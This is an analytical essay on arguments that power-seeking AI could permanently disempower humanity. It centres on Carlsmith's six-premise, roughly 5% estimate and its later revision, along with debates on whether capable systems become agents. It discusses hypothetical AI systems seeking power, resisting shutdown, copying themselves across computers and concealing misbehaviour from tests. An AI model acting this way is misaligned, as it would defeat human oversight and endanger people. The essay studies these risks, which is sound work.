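# Capability, Agency and Irreversible Power as Separate Steps in AI Risk Arguments

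## The four links and why they are kept apart

Arguments that artificial intelligence could permanently disempower humanity usually have four steps. People build highly capable AI systems, some of those systems pursue goals, some of the systems with goals try to gain power over people and resources, and humans can never take back some of the power those systems gain. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls this argument one leading reason for concern about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, and cites work from 2012 onwards that defends it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises and assigns each a probability.

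Four links are enough to see the structure. A link here is one step in the chain, stated so that it can be true or false given that the earlier steps are true:

- A: People build AI systems with advanced capability.
- B: Some of those systems have goal-directed agency.
- C: Some of those agents have a power-seeking disposition.
- D: Some of those power-seekers gain irreversible power.

No link logically implies the next, because one can always describe a system, real or imaginary, that reaches one link but not the one after it.

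### What each link claims

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, regardless of what it tends to do unprompted. Carlsmith's threshold is outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Several smaller systems working together can meet this threshold, and they don't need to match humans at everything. He concedes that it is low enough to include some systems that might not threaten anyone even in aggregate, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

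A system can meet this standard without pursuing any goal. Carlsmith observes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021. His more instructive example is a language model like GPT-3 that receives the opening words of an excellent business plan and continues the text. The result might be a plan that a company could follow. But if the model did not produce the text to achieve a goal, it did not plan, and any goal comes from the person who acts on the plan.

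Goal-directed agency means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith calls this "agentic planning", and his central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes they rate well. An AI system qualifies if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour. It need not contain an explicit objective function, have long-term goals or plan in all circumstances. By this standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses that model to choose moves, both count as agents, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not.

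AlphaGo models only the Go board, so it could not plan to acquire money or computers. Carlsmith therefore adds a further property, strategic awareness. A system has it if the models it plans with represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out roughly as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith calls a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system. In the four-link version, strategic awareness goes with agency, at B, because an agent that cannot represent power cannot plan to get it.

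A power-seeking disposition is a tendency to gain or keep influence over people and resources in ways the designers did not intend. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, anything that would be useful in a given setting to almost any agent, whatever its goals. Money, computing resources and continued operation are obvious examples. A system can have this disposition for a long time before it meets a situation that triggers it.

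Carlsmith's example of an agent content with narrow means is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but its objectives are faulty, and in certain storms it sends electricity to only one. People in the other town may suffer badly. But the system does not hack into extra computers to improve its routing or resist when engineers come to remove it from the grid, so the damage stays within the influence it already had. Carlsmith contrasts agents that do seek power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. He also considers a version of the grid system that has full strategic awareness but never considers plans that involve seeking power. He thinks such a system is possible in principle but suspects it would be delicate to train. How common such agents would be depends largely on instrumental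 convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would find power useful for reaching them.

Irreversible power is control over humanity's future that humans can no longer take back. A power-seeking AI system can be stopped early and easily. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a lab notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts it down. A system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of. Success depends on the system's own ability and on its opposition, which may include other AI systems, some of them working for humans. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales.

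Irreversibility also needs separate evidence from harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but it was recoverable. For disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions: humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, and no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. Heavy dependence on machines does not meet these conditions if people can still revise the arrangement. Neither a long interruption of human control nor a failure to regain control by a particular date is enough on its own. D is therefore hard to check, because direct confirmation would come only when people could no longer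 act on it.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The marginal probability of a claim is its probability with nothing else assumed. Its conditional probability is its probability assuming other stated claims are true. The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A).

To get the probability that all four links hold, one multiplies the probability of the first by the conditional probability of each later link:

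P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B) × P(D|A,B,C)

A traveller changing trains in the evening illustrates the chain rule. Her first train runs late one time in five. When it does, she misses her connection half the time. In two out of five of those cases, the train she missed was the last of the night. On one in four of those nights, every hotel near the station is full. The probability that all four things happen and she ends up on a bench is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01, or one journey in a hundred.

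Now suppose that the hotels fill up on only one night in twenty. That is the marginal probability of full hotels. The chain uses one in four because the same late train has stranded other passengers who also want rooms. Someone who put one in twenty into the product would get an answer that is a fifth of the correct one.

The rule holds whenever the earlier links have a probability above zero, since the conditional probabilities are otherwise undefined. Writing each conditional probability as the fraction that defines it cancels all the denominators and leaves the probability of the four claims together. The links do not have to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about their own use of the rule. They multiply the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe by the probability that it ends in a permanent loss, and they add that the product is neither a numerical estimate nor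 a demonstration that one thing causes the other. So anyone who finds a total absurdly low or high has to dispute the numbers that went into it, not the multiplication.

People can also disagree about what the total covers. Each proposition after the first concerns the systems picked out by the one before it, so D cannot be true unless A, B and C are also true, and the product is the probability of this one scenario. Humanity might lose control in other ways. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual one, in which institutions hand over one consequential decision after another, each handover reasonable by itself, until people have lost the means to reverse them. This could happen without any AI system seeking anything. The product for the chain can therefore be low while the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is higher.

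### What the separation is for

The chain rule only gives back the probability of D, but estimating each link separately shows disagreements that a single number would hide. Suppose two readers both grant that people will build highly capable systems. The first gives 0.9 to agency, 0.1 to a power-seeking disposition given agency, and 0.5 to irreversible power given both. The second gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Both arrive at 4.5%, but the first thinks that people will probably build agents and that most will be harmless, while the second thinks that agents would be dangerous but that people probably won't build them. An argument that should change one reader's estimate may therefore not affect the other's. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for using numbers. He holds his own very lightly (the total was about 5% by 2070 when he published, and he later raised it above 10%), but thinks that they communicate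 his best guesses and allow more productive disagreement than a phrase like "significant risk".

Keeping the links separate also helps match evidence to the right claim. A system's outstanding result in mathematics or software engineering bears on A. It is at best indirect evidence that the system pursues goals of its own, and weaker evidence still that people could not stop it. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, documents over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, from car crashes to biased lending decisions. These cases show that safeguards around AI do fail, but not that a system sought power, still less that it kept it. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each arrow in a proposed pathway. That seems right as a rule for arguments, though a single finding can sometimes bear on two arrows.

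The third use of separating the links is to show where different measures would act. If every link is necessary, breaking any one prevents the outcome. Developers could automate work with specialised systems that do not plan, which acts on B. They could also train agents away from unintended power-seeking, which acts on C. Governments and companies could improve the monitoring and shut-down procedures that determine D. Halving any one factor halves the product if the other factors stay the same.

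An intervention aimed at one link may also change another. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Such training could make power-seeking rarer and so lower P(C|A,B). But the systems that still sought power would be the ones best at concealment, so P(D|A,B,C) could go up. Someone who lowered their estimate for C but kept the one for D unchanged would then overstate how much the training had reduced the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly caution that blocking an essential transition in one of their pathways can reduce the risk along that pathway, but that anyone making a claim about overall risk also has to consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

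### Dependence and distinctness

Any estimate built from these links has to account for the dependence between them. The forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive, meaning that the disaster requires several conditions together. In such a model, the total probability can't exceed that of the least likely condition, and how far below that it falls depends on how strongly the links support each other. The chain rule accounts for this fully, but only if the estimator supplies true conditional probabilities, which is hard. To judge D, a person has to picture a world in which highly capable agents already exist and already seek power, and then ask what else is probably true of that world. For instance, its AI systems may be far beyond the minimum that A required, or its institutions may have ignored earlier warnings. Carlsmith lists the difficulty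 of imagining such updates among the possible biases of his method, because it can lead people to treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

The other question is whether the links are distinct claims. The examples above show that each link can be described without the next, but the answer also depends heavily on how an author words the definitions. Carlsmith says he tried to build a certain kind of prediction into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness: a system planning towards faulty objectives will by default seek power when power would serve those objectives and the system can recognise this. With definitions that strong, P(C|A,B) is high partly because of what the words mean, and the real uncertainty is in B, whether anyone will build agents of that kind. With weaker definitions, B is easier to grant but C needs a fuller argument. Carlsmith warns that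 people can slide between the weaker and stronger concepts as they reason. Someone who did so would give B the high probability that suits the weak definition and C the high probability that suits the strong one, so the product would be too high even if the arithmetic were correct.

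## How Carlsmith's report conditions and multiplies its premises

Carlsmith argues from six premises, and several of them cover more than one of the four links. All six concern what happens by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to find out whether the claims are true. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
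3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after deployment than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than about $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

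Premise 3 relies on what Carlsmith calls practical PS-alignment (PS stands for power-seeking). A system has this property if it does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives, though it might still behave badly on inputs it never receives.

Premise 1 covers link A and part of link B, since an APS system has agentic planning and strategic awareness by definition. Carlsmith's report therefore has no separate probability for capability. Someone who is confident that machines will outperform human researchers, but unsure whether anyone will know how to make them plan, has to combine both opinions in one probability. Premise 2 belongs to link B.

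Premise 3 is mostly about C, but it compares two engineering problems and also depends on what people would be willing to deploy. It can be true even if nobody ever builds a misaligned system. Premise 4 covers building and deploying such systems, as well as their power-seeking. It also covers part of D, because systems that do a trillion dollars of damage have already had some success in seeking power. Premise 5 covers the rest of D. Premise 6 is outside the chain because it is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be.

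### The credences and what each one assumes

Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. Premise 1 is unconditional, so its 65% is an ordinary forecast of AI progress. Carlsmith spends little time on it and encourages readers with other forecasts to use their own. He relies partly on research at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. The model's probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 is above 65%. He also cites a 2017 survey of experts. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the question. For full automation of labour, it dropped to 3% or 10%. He doesn't give these figures much weight, but he thinks that going below 10% for APS systems would be "weirdly confident".

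Carlsmith gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, assuming that engineers know how to build APS systems and can afford to. His main reason is that he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that these properties are less useful than they seem, and that collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, could do the work equally well. He is wary of relying on his own intuition that a given task requires planning.

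This 80% concerns APS systems, a much narrower class than AI agents, and a single attempt to build an APS system would not make premise 2 true. People sometimes misread the figure as the chance that anyone will try to build agentic AI, which makes it look absurdly low. Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to be important in the economy whatever happens, and he thinks they are "basically the only game in town" if premise 2 fails. A lab could still build an APS system out of scientific curiosity in that case without making the premise true.

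Carlsmith also uses "incentives" more broadly than people usually do. If people will buy tables, and the most efficient tables to make are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Similarly, premise 2 can be true even if nobody wants an AI system to have strategic awareness, as long as the most efficient methods produce it. This makes the premise easier to satisfy than it sounds. But it doesn't specify how much money or how many builders it takes for incentives to be strong, so two people who give it 80% and 95% may disagree more about the meaning of "strong" than about the future.

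Premise 3 assumes that APS systems are feasible and that many organisations stand to gain from building them, but not that the systems are dangerous. Carlsmith gives it a probability of 40%. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, especially with methods like today's machine learning, in which developers select systems for measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Practical alignment requires less, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult it would be. Developers could limit what a system can do and which situations it encounters, and he thinks it plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way".

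The comparison in premise 3 gives Carlsmith another reason for doubt, because it excludes misaligned systems that fail their tests and so are unattractive to deploy. He expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system hides them, and he regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour that benefits only systems with particular incentives. But developers may misjudge a very profitable system, or may deploy it despite knowing the risk because their competitors are less careful.

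Conditioning on the earlier premises clearly affects premise 4, to which Carlsmith gives 65%. If the incentives are strong and the tempting systems are much easier to build than the safe ones, people are probably building the tempting ones, and he thinks this raises the probability of serious failures "a lot". He is also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and expects the least responsible builders to put pressure on the rest. He leaves 35% against the premise because smaller failures would probably have warned people beforehand, the systems might have limited abilities or short planning horizons, and almost everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such a large mistake. The threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so a trillion dollars is a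 very large loss, but one a country can survive.

For premise 5, the estimator has to imagine the aftermath of that disaster. AI systems have taken enough power to do enormous damage, and if there were earlier warnings, people did not respond to them adequately. That failure is evidence about how well governments and companies will respond this time. Carlsmith thinks things would be "looking dire" in such a world. He still gives the premise only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the complete disempowerment of humanity, and because people might start to respond effectively at that point, particularly if AI capabilities were growing slowly.

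Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. The premise is that disempowerment, if it happens, would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to civilization. It might not if the AI systems in charge went on to create something good. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent agents will discover the right objectives, which Carlsmith calls a bad reason. He argues that a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

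### From six numbers to about 5%

The multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The table also gives two figures for each premise, calculated from the same credences. The running product is the probability that every premise up to and including that row is true. The last column is the probability that all the earlier premises are true but the one in that row is false.

| Premise | Credence | Running product | Chain breaks here |
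| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Practical alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Power-seeking costs over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Of the 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe, about 79 percentage points come from cases where at least one of the first three premises is false: APS systems are not feasible by 2070, there are no strong incentives to build them, or aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. If all three premises are true, Carlsmith's numbers imply about a one in four chance of catastrophe. They also imply a 13.5% overall chance of an AI power-seeking disaster costing over a trillion dollars, which would be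 alarming by itself and is much higher than the headline figure.

The deadline affects the credence in every premise. Premise 1 is true whether APS systems become feasible in 2030 or in 2069, but in the second case there is hardly any time for the other premises to come true. The credences in the later premises therefore have to average over different arrival dates. Carlsmith says that a later deadline, or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his numbers. Setting premise 1 to 100% and leaving the other credences unchanged would raise the product to 7.9%.

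Carlsmith's 5% estimate became anything from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end estimates for all the premises. This range doesn't require extreme inputs, since six credences of 46% multiply to about 1% and six of 86% multiply to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He takes this instability as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, and adds that the variation towards higher risk may be especially worrying.

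Carlsmith also tried a rough model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that repeatedly draws values from the range given for each input. This narrowed the spread a bit, but he notes that the sampling misses some correlations. If the tool draws each value separately, it will usually combine a high value for one premise with a middling or low value for another, so extreme results are rare. But someone who learned that misaligned objectives are much harder to detect than they had thought would probably raise premises 3, 4 and 5 together. Separate draws don't account for this kind of discovery, so the resulting range is too narrow to the extent that such discoveries are likely.

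Carlsmith has two general doubts about his argument. It feels like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI. He says he tried, hazily, to include these doubts in his probabilities. That seems reasonable, but a small cut to every credence greatly reduces their product. Cutting each of six credences by a tenth would lower the product by 47%. Carlsmith doesn't say how much he took off or where, so a reader can't tell how much of the 5% reflects the individual premises and how much reflects a general discount.

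### Three biases and the reworded versions

Carlsmith names three ways a many-step estimate can go wrong. People may not update enough on the earlier premises. The estimate may also depend on the number of premises, since people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

In an appendix, he restates the argument with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), they are much harder to align in practice than to make superficially attractive (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that is an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to about 5%. His 35% is lower than the earlier 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and fewer misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy without them. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives,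 the two figures imply only 15% for the alignment premise in a world without them, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

This version could reduce the effect of multiplying many premises. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get past 53% with six premises, however good the evidence, but can reach 73% with three. It could also help people who update too little, because they no longer need separate conditional estimates for the deployment, the trillion-dollar disaster and the final loss of control. But they still have to judge how those events depend on each other, and nobody else can see that judgment in the single figure of 20%. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument can hide how many things have to happen. He points out that some events do require many conditions, and that a possible bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better. He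 thinks splitting the argument into more premises might be valuable too, although he doesn't attempt it.

The shorter version is a weak check on Carlsmith's estimate. Every scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version's total should be at least as high as the longer one's, but it is 4.6% and the longer one's is 5.1%. That gap is trivial compared with his uncertainty. More importantly, he says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. He doubts that the exercise did much to remove bias, especially since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone who had never seen the longer argument would provide a better test.

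The appendix also has positively worded versions, one with three premises and one with six, where each premise describes a way for things to go well. The six-premise version assigns 35% to APS systems not being feasible, then 20% to no strong incentives, and 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% to the remaining steps. Any one of these is enough to prevent this particular catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 minus the product of the chances that each fails, or about 95%, rather than the product of the listed probabilities.

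Positive wording can expose a framing effect. Someone who avoids high numbers will understate the danger under the original wording and the safety under the positive wording, so comparing the two answers shows roughly how large the effect is. Carlsmith's six positive numbers are 100% minus the originals, so comparing them can't reveal a framing effect. Positive wording also doesn't keep an estimator from updating too little on the earlier premises. To estimate how likely power-seeking is to stay short of total disempowerment, the estimator must still imagine a world in which incentives were strong, alignment was much harder and a trillion-dollar disaster has already happened.

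None of these versions removes the third problem, and Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. People might accidentally deploy a dangerous APS system that was not attractive to deploy. They might build one without strong incentives to do so, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. The three-premise version covers the second case because it drops the premise about incentives, but it still leaves out the other two. To account for such cases, Carlsmith adds perhaps a percentage point or two to the total, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". This adjustment excludes disasters that do not centre on AI systems seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

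### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen above 10%. Because this is an overall probability, the fairest comparison is with his earlier 6% or 7%, which included a point or two for other routes, although people usually quote the change as a rise from 5%. He did not change the six credences in the text, so they still multiply to 5%.

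Modest increases in the first five credences, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would double the product to 10% even if the sixth stayed at 95%. A higher forecast for AI progress would not be enough by itself, since certainty about premise 1 gives only 7.9%. A product above 10% also needs higher credences in later premises. Outside forecasts for premise 1 did change quickly. Carlsmith reported in 2021 that Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave a 54% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. By September 2023 the figure was above 90%, according to rileyharris (2023) in *Summary*.

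In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version of the report less than half as long. Its conclusion repeats the estimate of more than 10% and describes the likelihood of the separate steps in words. He thinks it "more likely than not" that building powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime, and "quite plausible" that it will be difficult to stop them from seeking power in unintended ways. This version appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

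The 2025 version of the argument has the same structure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces its six premises, which still have a deadline of 2070. However, he treats them as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it. This doesn't affect Thorstad's own argument, because he disputes the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power and doesn't multiply any probabilities. But the 2021 credences don't apply to his list. The 40% for premise 5 is the probability of permanent disempowerment in a world that has already suffered a trillion-dollar AI disaster. The unconditional probability of that disempowerment, calculated from the same credences, is about 5%, or slightly more if one counts scenarios that skip an earlier premise.

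## From capability to goal-directed agency

Carlsmith bases his 80% for premise 2 on three ways capable systems could become agents. Agency may be useful for the work people want done, the available training methods may produce it whether or not the work needs it, or it may arise as a by-product of making systems sophisticated. He puts most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

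### Three routes to agency

Planning helps a system with tasks in complicated, unfamiliar environments where it has few chances to learn by trial and error. Such tasks include launching a product, running a series of experiments and winning an election, as well as many of the smaller jobs within them, such as deciding whom to consult or how to divide a budget. Strategic awareness helps because a system that does business or military planning has to understand what is going on around it. Carlsmith extends the argument to systems that only answer questions. A forecasting system might do better if it planned which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

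He is wary of claims about which tasks require planning, partly because arguments that AI systems will need whatever ability humans use for a task have a poor track record. Playing StarCraft well seems to take high-level planning, but he couldn't tell whether AlphaStar, a system that carries out long and flexible strategies in the game, plans in the relevant sense. Driving seems to take a broad understanding of the world, but self-driving cars manage with little. Developers may also have reasons not to build agents. Specialised systems may suit specialised work better, and developers may worry that agents would be dangerous or deserve moral concern.

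On the second route, the task doesn't have to require agency. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to build one system that learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith imagines developers training planners with a broad picture of the world, perhaps in simulations where many agents interact, and then adapting them to particular jobs. Developers instead got broad ability mainly from training models to predict text. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) points out that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. Developers have to train it to act as one, and they now do so routinely because it improves performance on hard problems. The second route therefore looks like a weak explanation of where general ability comes from, but a stronger one of what developers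 then do with it.

On the third route, agency arises without developers intending it. If they optimise a system hard enough for some other task, such as predicting text, its internal computation might come to include making and carrying out plans, because planning helps with the task. The developers might not be able to tell. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who compares this to natural selection. Natural selection optimised for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly. Agency could also come from separate modules that interact in unforeseen ways.

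The first and third routes are linked. Carlsmith notes that the third is more likely if the first is sound, since optimisation will tend to find planning where planning helps. Evidence that machines can do hard tasks well without planning would therefore weaken both, leaving the second route, which depends on training practices that developers could change.

### Whether hard tasks already require planning

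Some people think incentives are not the only link between capability and agency. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that any system able to design something that works in the real world is already planning.

Soares gives the example of engineers who want to design a protein factory as a step towards building molecular machines. They train a model to predict how proteins interact, and score it by the average squared error in the position of every atom. Most of those atoms are in the middle of an enormous enzyme, where their exact positions don't affect the design. The design depends on a few atoms at the binding site, and on whether the enzyme reacts there with a particular catalyst. Because the score weights all atoms equally, the model's effort goes to the wrong ones. To produce a working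 design, something has to focus the thinking on the questions that determine whether the design works, and Soares describes that focusing as planning in pursuit of an objective. He thinks asking for a working plan without it is like asking for an accurate picture of a maze that nobody has observed. It makes no difference to him whether the system controls machinery itself or only produces schematics for people to build.

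Carlsmith was sympathetic but asked whether this is the kind of planning that matters. Planning interests him because of instrumental convergence, so it has to be the kind that would respond to an opportunity for power. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter without doing other things that would help it survive. AlphaStar executes clever plans in StarCraft that wouldn't transfer to strategy elsewhere. Carlsmith calls such systems "sphexish", after the Sphex wasp, which is known for mechanically repeating an elaborate nesting routine when interrupted. Perhaps an AI system could design molecular machines in this way, with planning too brittle or too domain-specific to generalise. Soares agreed that if a sphexish method existed, pursuing it should immediately become the top priority, but he didn't expect one to be feasible.

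Both men accept that hard design work requires attending to consequences. They disagree about whether a system that does this within a task will also plan beyond it. The protein example doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows only that something must direct the search. For a single protein, an engineer could direct it by giving the binding site more weight in the score. But a large project has thousands of sub-problems that nobody can list in advance, so the engineers would want the system to work out for itself what matters. Soares's position is much more plausible for projects like that.

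Soares made the claim more general in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever its mechanism, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argues that long real-world tasks are full of surprises, so a system can succeed at them only if it is good at getting round obstacles and back on course. He therefore considers such success without wanting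 "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

Soares himself called the point almost tautological, and critics pressed him on it. Suppose a person asks a language model how to reach some result, follows its advice, and comes back each time something goes wrong. The person and the model together keep returning to the same target, but the model by itself need not want anything to be a good tool for a long task. Soares's defenders can reply that if software takes over the person's part, the combined system does want things in his sense. Both sides are right about the system they describe. One participant in the discussion suggested asking first whether success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then whether the wants will be transparent and controllable. That order seems right. The first answer establishes little by itself, because an agent that reliably wants whatever its user asks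 for satisfies B without supporting C.

On the first question, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* introduces simple, automatically generated tests of "persistence", "dexterity" and "adaptability", and compares agents' scores on them with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. An adaptability test modelled on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results fit Soares's picture, but they would also appear if better models were better at everything. The tests measure adaptability as an ability, so a high score doesn't show that a system will pursue anything when nobody has asked it to.

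### Services, modules and a non-agentic scientist

Even if long tasks require planning, no single AI system has to do all of it. Eric Drexler's 2019 model of comprehensive AI services describes advanced AI as a collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, without one general agent in charge. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel, of a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four has the goal of maximising earnings within the law, but the combined system plans towards that goal because someone designed it to.

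Carlsmith therefore counts the arrangement as an agent, and modularity alone does not break the link between A and B. Modularity does let people intervene, since a human could do one of the jobs, such as judging whether a plan is ethical. But Carlsmith expects pressure to automate that job too as the humans become the slowest part.

Garfinkel thinks the difference between unified and modular systems may matter more than this suggests. In a review that follows Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he notes that the tasks in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability are rarely performed by individuals, but by large networks of people and tools. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station with the help of many pieces of software. If AI systems take over such work in a similarly distributed way, the history of institutions may be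 a better guide to their behaviour than human psychology. Problems might come more from how people connect the parts than from how they train each one. Keeping humans involved would then look more promising, and Garfinkel is generally more optimistic about a world in which any power-seeking emerges from the whole system.

Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often go wrong. His one doubt was that if engineers don't know how to program basic cognitive tasks by hand, they may not know how to assemble complicated combinations of modules by hand either, and most of the useful thinking may end up inside the trained parts. Soares is more pessimistic. He expects that combining many safe, weak systems usually won't produce a very capable one, and that when it does, the safety of the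 parts won't carry over to the whole.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed in 2025 designing AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit uncertainty. It would explain the world without acting in it to reach goals. The proposal directly challenges strong coupling because it aims for high capability without agency in science, one of the domains on Carlsmith's list. But his point about forecasting applies here too. A system that answers difficult questions may benefit from planning its own inquiries, so planning might develop in training even if the system starts without tools or goals. Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using the system as a guardrail on AI agents, which would be useful only if other people kept building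 them.

### What experiments have measured

A language model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. The study therefore combined behavioural tests with probes, which check whether information about the goal can be read from a model's internal activations. The agent coped well with changes to the environment that did not increase its difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals influenced its behaviour.

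Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated ability from its use with a formula:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with little skill can still score 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

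The experiment tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the models had to find the two tallest blocks from noisy measurements, which they could repeat as often as they liked. In another, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this. Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, and used the results to simulate how well a model would do if it applied all its skills to the full task.

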